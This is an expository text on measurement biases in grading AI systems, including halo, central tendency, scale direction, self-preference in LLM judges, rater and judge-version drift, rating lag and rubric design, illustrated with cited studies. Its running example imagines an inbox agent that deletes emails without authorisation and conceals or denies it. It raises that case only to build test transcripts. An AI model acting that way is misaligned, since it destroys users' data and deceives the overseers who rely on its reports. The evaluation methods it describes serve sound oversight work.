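A company can also test for halo directly by editing a transcript. If it changes only the agent's closing message so that the agent conceals a deletion, the disclosure score should rise. If the reversibility score also rises, the judge has let one criterion influence another.

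### Bunching in the middle

Some evaluators avoid the ends of a scale, a habit called central tendency. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found it in the scoring of a test that doctors use to screen for dementia. Patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and a scorer grades the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers chose 597 drawings, about 100 for each human score, and had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet grade them.

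GPT-5 came closest to the human scores and was within one point of them on 92% of the drawings. But it often missed the human score at the ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people scored 0. It gave a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings that people scored 5, and a 5 to only 22 of them.

Any imperfect evaluator would make some errors towards the middle, because errors on a 0 can only go up and errors on a 5 can only go down. The researchers therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on human-scored drawings. GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0% of drawings and the image model on 25.6%. GPT-5 was also less accurate overall, so bunching may not explain all of the difference.

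The two ends of the scale may also have different problems. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that people scored 0 and to only two of those they scored 1, so it could recognise the worst drawings but was reluctant to use the lowest grade. At the top, it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that people scored 4 and to 22 that people scored 5. The researchers see this as evidence that the model can give a 5 but holds back, but a judge that only held back would still give more 5s to the better drawings. GPT-5 may not have distinguished a 4 from a 5 the way people did.

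When the researchers added thirty scored examples to the prompt, five for each grade, GPT-5 gave a 5 to 52% of the drawings that humans had graded 5, up from 22%. The improvement was smaller for drawings that humans had graded 0, where agreement rose from 35% to 41%. The researchers also tried removing the medical wording from the prompt, in case it made the model cautious about anything resembling a diagnosis. This made the grades worse, and GPT-5 then gave a 5 to only 5% of the drawings that humans had graded 5.

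Bunching is harder to detect without human scores. A lack of 0s and 4s among the inbox grades could mean that the judge avoids them or that most transcripts deserve grades in between. To tell which, the company could add a few extreme transcripts, such as one in which the agent permanently deletes the whole inbox and denies it. If the judge gives this transcript a 3, it is avoiding the top grade.

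If two people have graded the transcripts independently, their grades can also help to check for bunching, even though neither set is the truth. On the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli found that the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. These gaps exaggerate the bunching, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that people underrated, and any fair second score for those would be higher. Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's scores and compared the models' scores with the other person's. All eleven models still bunched on two of the four sets, but the pattern was absent on the third and mostly reversed on the fourth.

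Subtracting a constant can't correct bunching, because the low grades have to go down and the high ones up. Stretching the Portuguese scores as well as shifting them reduced the typical error only slightly, from 160 points to 154. A more flexible correction raised it to 178, because it overfitted the 100 anchor essays.

### The length and direction of the scale

The choice of numbers can also affect the grades. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models grade 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks, on tasks such as judging summaries and detecting toxic language. Agreement between the human average and the model average, measured by the ICC, was highest on the 0-to-5 scale:

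| Scale | ICC between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

These differences are small for 150 items, and the one between 0–5 and 0–100 could easily be due to chance. Agreement on 0–10 also didn't fall between the other two, as it should have if a longer scale by itself made agreement worse. Evaluators could use fractions on every scale, so the longer ones didn't allow finer distinctions. The best scale also varied by task, with agreement highest on 0–10 for open-ended questions and on 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences are. The study supports 0–5 as a reasonable default, but a company should test it on its own task.

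The company can run such a test without ground truth by having a judge grade the same transcripts on two scales, converting the grades to a common range, and comparing them. In the study, each model's grades on the three scales agreed closely for toxic language, with an average ICC of 0.95. For open-ended questions, the average was 0.74, and for one small model it was only 0.48. However, the models' answers varied randomly from run to run, so part of the disagreement would also have appeared between two runs on the same scale.

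In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the descriptions in each rubric but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 very poor. They then subtracted each reversed grade from 6 to return it to the original scale. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same result either way, apart from its usual variation, which the study allowed for by running the original rubric twice.

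In a second run with the original rubric, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own grades for summaries 97.7% of the time. When the numbers were reversed, it gave the same grade only 80.8% of the time, a drop of about 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4's agreement fell by only about 4 points, from 86.2% to 81.9%. Without the second run, the two judges would have looked about equally robust to reversal. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal lowered agreement in 34 of 35 cases, and by more than two percentage points in 30.

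For most judges, the effect on summaries was smallest when they checked facts against the source text and largest when they judged coherence or relevance. Judges may rely more on the numbers when the text gives them less to check. But the pattern has exceptions, such as safety, where the effect was large even though the criteria were fairly explicit.

The test shows that the numbers influence the grades, but not that the original grades are wrong. High numbers usually mean good quality, so a reversed scale may confuse a judge. This is a concern when grading the inbox agent, because a 4 means the worst conduct. Kim and colleagues tested only scales of quality, so their results don't show how well judges handle a scale that normally runs from good to bad. The company could test this by reversing its own scale.

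The researchers recommend averaging the grades from both directions, which brought them closer to human grades than a single run did in 13 of 14 cases. Averaging two runs in the same direction can also help. When the researchers compared two-run methods for four judges on five benchmarks, mixing directions never clearly beat both of the same-direction averages. The main advantage of mixing directions is that the result no longer depends on which direction someone chose.

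### Self-preference

A model judge's high scores for its own text don't prove self-preference, because the text may be better. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, 2026) addressed this with human scores. They collected 90 students' explanations of what a piece of computer code does. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, wrote feedback on all 90, and nine teaching assistants wrote feedback on 30 each. Three of the researchers scored all 360 messages out of 10 without knowing who had written them, and o1 scored them with the same rubric.

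The people also rated o1's feedback highly, at 8.50 on average. The nine assistants' averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63, and seven of them were below o1's. But o1 scored its own feedback higher than the people did, and scored the assistants lower.

The design separates the difference in quality that people also find from the extra difference that appears only in the model's scores. Suppose people give a model's feedback an average of 8 and the assistants' feedback 7, while the model gives 9 and 6. The model's gap is 3 points and the people's gap is 1, so the difference people find doesn't account for the other 2 points. Leniency alone doesn't explain them either, because a lenient judge would raise both averages.

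Perhaps o1 favours any text that is predictable to it, including text from similar models, rather than its own work specifically. Chen and colleagues cite research in support of this, but they tested only one judge and one model's feedback, so they could not check whether o1 also favours feedback from other models.

Part of the gap may also come from how o1 understood the rubric. The three people had helped to write it and had discussed their disagreements over three practice rounds, while o1 had only the text. Their scores also differed from o1's on feedback that o1 hadn't written. For example, they preferred one assistant's feedback to another's, while o1 preferred the second. The human scores could also be biased, since people could have recognised the model's style and marked it down.

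Without human scores, researchers can have several models grade one another's work and check whether each scores its own work higher than the others do, after adjusting for how severely each one grades. With only two models, this can't show which one is biased, because if each prefers its own work, one preference may be correct. Using a judge from another company removes the most direct conflict of interest, but not a shared preference for familiar text.

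Claude models rated Claude's own share of the work for Anthropic's automation index, which raises a similar question about whether they favour Claude. Anthropic could replace Claude's name with another model's in a sample of the records and have Claude rate them again. If the ratings fell by more than they vary between repeated runs, the name had raised them. Even if the ratings stayed the same, Claude could still be favouring its own work because it recognises the style or finds the reasoning familiar.

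## Drift and lag: biases that develop over time

Suppose the company grades 100 of the inbox agent's transcripts every month, and the average grade falls from 2.4 in March to 1.9 in August. The agent may have become more careful. The evaluators may also have got used to small breaches, a more lenient colleague may have joined them, or the provider of the model judge may have released a new version. The grades have drifted if they fell for one of these last three reasons while the agent behaved as before. Grades can also lag behind the agent. If it becomes reckless in September, the average will still look good until that month's transcripts are graded.

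### Evaluators who change their standards

An evaluator who gives the first unauthorised deletion a 3 may give a similar one a 2 after seeing fifty others. People also change their minds about what they are looking for, which Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named "criteria drift". They watched nine developers use EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria and grades into automatic checks on a language model's output. The model's task was to identify entities, such as brands, mentioned in tweets.

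Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. An output with nine proper nouns and one exception would fail under the early standard and pass under the later one.

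One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. This keeps the grades comparable, but they reflect a standard the evaluator no longer holds.

The study was small, and some participants stopped after ten grades, so their criteria might have settled with more practice. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs, and new outputs keep arriving. They also expect criteria to shift when developers change the model that produces the outputs. Such a shift could hide progress. If a new version of the inbox agent reports nearly everything it does, evaluators may start to penalise vague wording that they would have accepted from the old version, and the average disclosure score may stay the same.

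Criteria drift is most harmful when evaluators grade transcripts in date order, because later transcripts are then always graded by the later standard. If the company shuffles the March and April transcripts together, both months get the same mix of standards, but the March grades arrive a month late. Alternatively, the company can revise the rubric openly and regrade the earlier transcripts.

### Updates to a model judge

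A provider can change a model judge's standard overnight. In the audit of essay scoring described earlier, Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays.

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
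| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they had no consistent direction. Sonnet's scoring became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see scores fall by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, even if the pupils wrote equally well.

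Agreement with human scores, measured by weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of the five pairs, and it fell by about 0.11 with the update to Sonnet 4.6. Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change severity but leave agreement about the same, so that people who monitored only agreement would miss them. These results show that monitoring agreement can reveal that a judge has changed, but a lower kappa doesn't show whether the judge became stricter or more lenient, or by how much.

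A more direct check uses anchor items. The company keeps a fixed set of transcripts with the old judge's grades, has the new version grade the same set, and calculates the average difference. In the audit, 20 anchor essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The 19-point change needed about 100. The differences on individual essays had standard deviations between 47 and 104 points, depending on the pair. With the smallest of these, the standard error of the average difference is

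$$\frac{47}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 10.5 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{47}{\sqrt{100}} = 4.7$$

A change of 19 points is less than two standard errors with 20 essays and about four standard errors with 100. The company should therefore decide how large a change would matter before choosing the number of anchors.

The severity correction described earlier also works across model versions. Sunkavalli applied it separately to Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, using 100 anchor essays for each. On average, this removed the false decline of 133 points, though any single use could still leave an error of up to about 13 points in either direction.

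These figures describe models on one hosting platform, so changes in the platform's software may have contributed to them. During the study, the provider also blocked access to Sonnet 4 for accounts like Sunkavalli's. Users who lost access could no longer run the old and new judges side by side, but a company that had already stored the old judge's grades for its anchors could still compare the two.

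### A new reviewer who hid an improvement

Changes in a human panel can be just as misleading. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a preliminary working paper, studies an AI agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers watched recordings and filled in a nine-part checklist that included freezes, conversation structure and latency (how long the agent takes to respond). The overall index is the average of the nine parts. The reviewers scored 2,611 interviews between March and August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart.

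Reviewer A scored interviews in every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each batch, and a third reviewer scored 47 interviews in a single batch. On the same batches, B's index scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. Zhang and Esposito write each score as a sum:

$$y_{irt} = \theta_t + \gamma_r + \varepsilon_{irt}$$

Here $y_{irt}$ is the score that reviewer $r$ gives interview $i$ in batch $t$. The agent's performance at the time is $\theta_t$, and $\gamma_r$ is the amount by which the reviewer's scores are always higher or lower. The last term covers everything else, such as an unusually difficult interview. If reviewer $r$ scores a share $s_{rt}$ of the batch, the batch average is

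$$\bar{y}_t = \theta_t + \sum_r s_{rt}\gamma_r + \bar{\varepsilon}_t$$

If we set A's $\gamma$ to 0, B's is −0.79. While A works alone, the middle term is 0. When B takes half of the batch, it becomes 0.5 × (−0.79), or about −0.4. The agent then has to improve by about 0.4 standard deviations to keep the raw average where it was.

This is roughly what happened. By 10 August, B was scoring 112 of the 260 interviews in the batch (43%), which lowered the average by 0.34.

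| Change in the index from 9 May to 10 August | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Agent's performance, after adjusting for reviewers | +0.48 |
| Effect of the change in reviewers | −0.34 |
| Raw average | +0.13 |

The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. Over the whole period, the raw index rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, which is indistinguishable from no change, while the adjusted index rose by 0.102 a month. Zhang and Esposito also smoothed the adjusted index to reduce random variation between batches, and the smoothed index rose by 0.53 from late March to 10 August. Reviewer A scored interviews in every batch, so her scores need no adjustment. They rose by 0.124 a month.

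B scored latency 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did but conversation structure only 0.13 lower, so adjusting all of B's scores by the same amount would not have corrected them properly. The two agreed on whether the video froze and differed most where they had to judge a matter of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. The largest improvement was in conversation structure, where the share of interviews with a fault fell from 63% to 23%. Since A and B nearly agreed there, the change of reviewers explains little of that improvement.

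B was more lenient than A on one item, critical failures such as a dropped session, which he flagged 2.2 percentage points less often on the same batches. His arrival therefore hid an improvement in the index but exaggerated one in critical failures. The raw rate of critical failures fell by 1.16 points a month. The adjusted rate fell by 0.78 points a month, which could be due to chance. It rose from 2.8% to a peak of 6.3% in May before falling to 2.5%, so until May the agent's worst failures were becoming more common even as it improved on the index.

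### What overlapping evaluators can reveal

The adjustment works because A and B scored interviews from the same batches. Within a batch, the agent's performance is the same for both, so subtracting one reviewer's average score from the other's cancels it and leaves $\gamma_A - \gamma_B$. When one reviewer scores two batches, her $\gamma$ cancels instead, and the difference between her averages estimates how much the agent changed. This requires the firm to assign interviews without regard to difficulty. If B always got candidates with poor internet connections, he would look stricter than he is.

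Overlap also helps detect drift in one person. If B gradually became more lenient and A did not, the gap between them would shrink from batch to batch. In the nine batches they shared, the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more variation than chance would usually produce, but it had no trend.

The adjusted index rose most, by 0.34, between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the firm had last logged a change to the agent in use. If A alone had become more lenient by that amount, B's scores would have fallen 0.34 further behind hers. Instead, the gap narrowed from 0.66 to 0.53, so a change in A alone is an unlikely explanation. But this check can't rule out that A and B both became more lenient, for instance after agreeing on a more generous way to apply the checklist, because the index would then have risen while the gap stayed about the same.

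As with the many-facet Rasch model, a shift shared by every evaluator looks the same in the scores as a change in what they grade, so more overlapping reviewers would not help. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that they cannot test for shared drift and assume stable standards, which they consider plausible because the checklist and reviewers stayed largely the same. Before 21 May, A was the only reviewer, so the overlap can't be used to detect drift in her standards during those weeks either.

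Regrading old items can reveal shared drift. Suppose the company mixes 20 transcripts from March into the August pile without telling the evaluators:

| Transcripts | Average grade given in March | Average grade given in August |
|---|---|---|
| 20 from March | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 100 from August | – | 1.9 |

The March transcripts haven't changed, so the fall from 2.4 to 2.1 is drift. The remaining difference, from 2.1 to 1.9, is between old and new transcripts scored under the August standard, and it suggests a real improvement of 0.2. Without the anchors, the company would have reported an improvement of 0.5.

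Human evaluators may recognise an old anchor transcript and repeat their earlier grade, so the company should avoid memorable cases and replace some anchors each time. A model judge that has no record of its earlier gradings doesn't have this problem. Old anchors also can't show how the standard has changed for behaviour that didn't exist in March. If the agent has since learned to schedule deletions, evaluators may have become more lenient about scheduled deletions while still giving every anchor the same grade. Anchors show only that the standard moved, so the company still has to decide whether the March or the August standard is better.

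Zhang and Esposito had no regraded anchors, but they compared the index with complaints, which don't depend on the reviewers. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, though the number of interview tickets stayed roughly flat while the number of interviews grew. This is evidence of an improvement but not of its size, because the firm was also recruiting candidates in new ways, and those candidates may have been more or less likely to complain.

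### Delays in continuous ratings

When people rate a recording as it plays, their ratings can lag seconds behind it. Researchers studying emotion in speech and video often ask raters to move a cursor as they watch, to show how positive or how agitated the speaker seems. The rater has to notice a change, decide what it means and move the cursor, and by then the speaker may be doing something else. *MSP-Conversation* (Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 70 hours of conversation rated this way.

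Mariooryad and Busso (2015), in *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, measured by hand how long six raters took to react to five clear emotional events. The delay averaged 3.18 seconds for activation (how calm or agitated the person was) and 3.45 seconds for valence (how negative or positive). Most delays were between one and six seconds, but one reached almost ten. Half of all speaking turns in those recordings were shorter than 2.76 seconds, so a rating could easily be attached to the wrong turn.

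To correct the ratings, they shifted them back in time by the amount that made them match the speaker's facial movements best. They measured the match by mutual information, which indicates how much one quantity reveals about another. With $F$ for the facial movements and $R_\tau$ for the ratings shifted by $\tau$ seconds, the estimated delay is

$$\hat\tau = \arg\max_\tau \, I(F; R_\tau)$$

They tried shifts from 0 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.04 seconds and took the first peak. If there were only one facial measurement and it followed a normal distribution jointly with the ratings, the mutual information would be

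$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. If the correlation is 0.2 with no shift, 0.5 with a shift of four seconds and 0.3 with a shift of eight, the method chooses four.

The method needs no ground truth about the emotion, but assumes the face shows what the raters were responding to. If they listened mainly to the words, the estimate could be wrong. For ratings of how powerful the speaker seemed, facial movements carried little information, and the estimated delay was about ten seconds, which is implausible.

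Mariooryad and Busso tested the correction by using the ratings to train a program to recognise emotions. With the correction, the program's accuracy at sorting facial expressions into four levels of activation rose from 32.4% to 39.5%. The results for speech were mixed, and accuracy fell slightly with three levels of activation. The researchers derived the levels from the ratings, so shifting the ratings also changed the levels, and the accuracy figures don't all refer to the same categories.

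*Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* (2022) points out that moving every rating back by three seconds often worked about as well as estimating the delay. In that study, people marked laughter, and the researchers measured each person's delay directly. Everyone rated the same six examples, for which the researchers had already recorded exactly when the laughter began and ended. These examples served the same purpose as Cooke's seed questions.

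A fixed correction leaves some error, because delays also vary from moment to moment. *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations* (2019) criticises earlier methods for assuming the same delay for every sound. Averaging the ratings of people with different delays also distorts the result. If a speaker suddenly becomes angry and one rater reacts after two seconds and another after six, the average rises halfway at two seconds and the rest of the way at six, which makes the anger appear to have built up gradually.

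### Evidence that goes out of date

An accurate grade can become misleading by the time someone uses it. In Zhang and Esposito's study, about half the scores in a batch were ready within a week of the interviews, and batches were about two weeks apart. Just before new results arrived, the firm was therefore relying on interviews about three weeks old. The agent could have changed in the meantime, even if the firm hadn't altered it.

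They estimate how quickly old results lose their value by treating the agent's performance as something that moves unpredictably from week to week. Let $P_0$ be the variance that describes the uncertainty just after an evaluation, and let $q$ be the variance of the unpredictable movement in one week. After $s$ weeks, the uncertainty is $P_0 + qs$. If $D$ is the size of a change that matters to the firm, the uncertainty reaches that size when

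$$s = \frac{D^2 - P_0}{q}$$

The largest change in the index around any logged update to the agent was 0.20 standard deviations, so $D^2$ is 0.04. Movement that the log didn't account for had a standard deviation of 0.086 a week, which makes $q$ about 0.0074. The uncertainty they report after four weeks implies that $P_0$ is about 0.003. The formula then gives

$$s = \frac{0.04 - 0.003}{0.0074} \approx 5 \text{ weeks}$$

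After five weeks without an evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether there had been a change as large as the biggest effect it had measured from an update.

The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches give little information about how fast the agent moves. The formula also assumes gradual movement, whereas the index moved in a few steps. When Zhang and Esposito allowed for the jump in late May as well as the logged updates, the estimated weekly movement fell to zero. By that estimate, old results would stay informative until the next jump, whose timing is unknown. The overlap can't rule out that the jump was shared drift in the reviewers' standards, in which case even the five-week figure partly measures change in the evaluators.

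The same model gives a rule for how often to evaluate. When the sampling error in a batch is small compared with the movement between batches, the best interval is approximately

$$h^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}}$$

where $c$ is the cost of evaluating a batch and $\kappa$ measures how much uncertainty costs the firm. If $q$ is four times as large, the firm should evaluate twice as often. Zhang and Esposito didn't know $c$ or $\kappa$, so they could not say whether two weeks was the right interval. A company could start with its own estimates and add an evaluation after every planned update, since it knows when those will happen.

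### Panels that update slowly

Experts can also rely on outdated views when newer evidence is available. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected two kinds of evidence on this. Between June and October 2022, it asked 169 people for forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, including specialists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions). By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known.

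Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than specialists. Language models scored much higher than expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

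These errors don't by themselves show that the forecasters updated slowly. A forecaster who used all the evidence available in 2022, when they made their forecasts, could still have been surprised by what followed. All three benchmarks also measure language models, so one unexpected advance could explain every miss. To find out whether people update slowly, researchers need to ask the same people the same question more than once.

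The Forecasting Research Institute has begun repeating questions to a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first repeat of a question from the panel's opening round in summer 2025. Comparing the two rounds shows how much opinion has changed, but not whether it has changed enough.

In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a test for lag that doesn't require waiting for the outcome. If forecasters take in all the available evidence each time, their next revision is as likely to be up as down. Suppose a panel predicts a benchmark score of 60, then revises its forecast for the same date to 66, 70 and 73. The repeated upward revisions suggest that the panel was taking in old news a little at a time. One such series is weak evidence, since three revisions would all go the same way a quarter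 of the time by chance. Ten questions about AI don't provide ten independent tests, because the same advance can raise the forecasts on all of them.

A simple model shows how slow updating can hide an acceleration. Suppose experts estimate what percentage of a research job AI can currently do. Each year they move their old estimate $m$ part of the way towards the latest measurement $x$:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m_{\text{old}} + k\,(x - m_{\text{old}})$$

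If the true figure rises by $g$ points a year and the measurements are accurate, the experts eventually trail it by a constant $g(1-k)/k$. With $k = 0.3$ and a rise of 10 points a year, they trail by about 23 points. Their estimates then rise at the correct rate, even though each one is too low.

Now suppose the true figure starts rising by 20 points a year instead of 10. The experts' estimates rise by about 13 points in the first year, 15 in the second and 17 in the third. Someone who tracked only those estimates would at first think that progress had become 30% faster, when its pace had doubled.

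Revising slowly, with a small $k$, can be sensible when each measurement is noisy, because an expert who follows the measurements closely will keep changing her estimate for no good reason. It becomes a problem when her revisions keep going in the same direction. A company that surveys its staff about AI's effect on their work could check for this by asking the same people the same question each quarter. It should compare only people who answered in both of the quarters being compared, because a change in who responds can shift the average even if nobody changes their mind.

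### Records that separate drift from lag

Drift can make an agent appear to change when it hasn't, while lag can hide a real change. Both can happen at once. If the inbox agent gets worse in June while the evaluators become more lenient, and the company doesn't see the June grades until August, it may conclude that nothing happened. Keeping a few details with every grade makes much of this easier to separate.

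| Record | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Date of the agent's actions | When its behaviour changed |
| Date of the grading | When the standard changed |
| Evaluator, including the judge's exact version | Effects of a new person or model |
| Version of the rubric | Effects of new or reworded criteria |
| Version and settings of the agent | Changes that the company made itself |

The transcript date and the grading date together help distinguish a change in the agent from a change in the judge. Suppose that, because of a backlog, evaluators grade a transcript from 1 June on 20 June. If the agent changed on 10 June, grades change only for transcripts from after that date, whenever the evaluators read them. If the provider updated the judge on 10 June, the transcript from 1 June gets a different grade too. The backlog causes lag, but it also works like a set of anchors, because evaluators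 apply the new standard to old behaviour.

Comparing two sets of grades from the same weeks can also help. The firm in Zhang and Esposito's study had reviewers score interviews with a test version of its agent as well as the version in use. Their overall impression of the test version fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9 by early summer, while their impression of the version in use stayed about the same. If reviewers had become stricter in general, both would probably have fallen. The test version's nine checklist scores hardly changed, so something the checklist didn't cover bothered the reviewers, and a firm that recorded only the checklist would have missed the decline.

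Zhang and Esposito used the firm's detailed log of changes to the agent's code to check whether the index moved on dates when it should not have. The company that supplied the underlying model launched a new version on 23 April, but the interview agent kept using the old one. The index moved by only 0.02 standard deviations around that date, compared with 0.20 around the firm's own update eleven days earlier. Each comparison rests on only four batches, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

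Even this log left out settings stored outside the code, and a supplier can alter a model without changing its name, so the jump in late May has no confirmed cause. Some recordings were also faulty. When a candidate lost the connection and rejoined, a second recording could overwrite the first, and a reviewer might have taken the result for a failure by the agent. A log note from 9 August mentions this fault, but nobody recorded when it began, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the critical failures it explains.

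## Whether structure makes evaluators of AI behaviour more reliable

The company could ask its evaluators to grade the inbox agent from 0 to 4 without further guidance, describe each grade in a sentence, or write a rubric with thirty criteria. More structure takes longer to write and apply, so it is only worth adding if it improves the grades. Experiments on this seem to contradict each other. In one, model judges agreed about twice as well on questions with a rubric as on questions without one. In another, adding a rubric made judges less accurate than they were with no guidance.

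### Grading with and without a rubric

The higher agreement comes from Lin's study of examination answers, where the ICC was 0.466 on questions without published marking criteria and between 0.94 and 0.98 on the rest. The first figure is low because the marks on those questions varied so little, so this comparison can't show what the rubric contributed.

To find out, Lin took twelve questions that did have criteria and had the same six judges regrade the same answers with less guidance.

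| What the judges received | ICC | Spread between answers, relative to the full rubric (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 68% |

Removing the criteria did not measurably reduce reliability. Removing the official answer as well lowered agreement and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. The effect depended on whether judges could work out the correct answer themselves. They could do so for one mathematics question and one civics question, and their scores for different responses to these questions were as spread out as before. On questions they could mark only by consulting the official answer, the spread fell to about a third of what it had been.

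The judges' own ability also began to matter when they had no guidance. With the full rubric, more reasoning effort changed a judge's average score by at most 0.006 of full marks, and expensive models graded no more reliably than cheap ones. With no guidance, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna's scores differed from the full-rubric consensus by 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

No official answer exists for how serious it is to delete a user's junk mail. Three of Lin's twelve questions come closer to this case, because they were essay questions with published criteria but no official answer. They can't show whether criteria help, because the six models that wrote the essays got marks within 0.04 of one another whether the judges had a 26-level rubric or nothing.

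Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) found a much larger effect in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*. Four open models recommended treatment for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes, then graded all the recommendations out of 100 on seven questions, such as whether the drugs suited the patient's other illnesses. In one version, the judge had a rubric for each patient that listed the decisions a good recommendation should contain, and it scored each decision as absent, partial or complete. In the other, the judge chose the number directly, with only a general description of high and low scores.

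Judges without the rubric gave average scores between 74 and 78 on every question. With the rubric, the averages ranged from 27 to 66, and the middle half of the scores covered a range 1.7 to 3.7 times as wide. Half of the recommendations came from models that had consulted reference documents. Judges scored these 10 to 17 points higher than the others without the rubric, and 20 to 72 points higher with it.

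The test produced part of that wider gap. The documents helped models mention things the rubric listed, so a judge with the rubric was bound to reward them. A wider gap is also useful only if random variation grows less than the gap does. For the judge Gemma-4, scores varied between repeated runs by about 3 points either way. For Nemotron, the standard deviation between runs grew by a factor of 2.2, from 5.7 to 12.6 points. On the question about other illnesses, the gap between the two kinds of recommendation grew by a factor of only 1.76, averaged over all judges. If Nemotron's gap grew by about that much, the rubric made it worse at telling a better recommendation from a weaker one in a single run.

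The rubric also changed which model scored higher. Without it, judges scored Gemma-4's recommendations above Qwen-3.5's on all seven questions, but with it they scored Qwen-3.5's higher. No doctor graded the recommendations, so the study can't show which order is right. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference may come from the scoring format, because judges with the rubric gave many small scores instead of one large one. Having a judge read the rubric and then give a single score would separate the effect of the rubric's content from that of the format.

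The rubric for each patient gave the judge the right decisions, so it served much the same purpose as Lin's official answers. It lowered scores least, by 8 points, on the question about other illnesses, a subject on which the models probably had a lot of information. It lowered them most, by 50 points, on whether the treatment met the reimbursement rules of South Korea's health insurance system, which a judge can't apply without knowing them. In both studies, structure helped most where it supplied information that the judge lacked.

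For the inbox agent, such information could be an earlier message in which the user told the agent never to delete anything, or the email service's policy of emptying the trash folder after 30 days. The judge can learn from a criterion called "reversibility" what to consider, but not whether the emails can still be recovered. Neither study shows how much criteria help on their own when evaluators have only their judgement to rely on.

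### Detailed rubrics and brief ones

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND Corporation report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), compared five ways of applying a rubric. The simplest put the task, the scale and a description of each score into one prompt. Another had a model expand the rubric, a third used a separate yes-or-no question for each required item, and a fourth split the rubric into weighted subcriteria. In the fifth, a program searched for the instructions that worked best on synthetic examples.

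The researchers tested these methods on four sets of work that experts had already graded: school essays, chatbots' replies to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and transcripts of AI agents trying to order DNA online. The table gives the average distance between GPT-4.1's grades and the experts' grades, as a percentage of the scale. They didn't try every method on every set.

| Method | School essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | Agent transcripts |
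|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric in one prompt | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Rubric expanded by a model | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Separate yes-or-no items | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Weighted subcriteria | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Instructions tuned on synthetic examples | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

None of the elaborate methods clearly beat the original rubric with this judge, and several were much worse. On essays and biology answers, most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

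Some of the worst results look like faults in particular prompts. With the expanded rubric for harmful requests, four of the five judges had errors of 43.6% or 43.7%. With the tuned instructions for agent transcripts, four judges had an error of exactly 18.8%. Different models are unlikely to make errors of the same size unless they give nearly the same grades, so these instructions may have pushed the judges towards one end of the scale. A long rubric without that fault might do much better.

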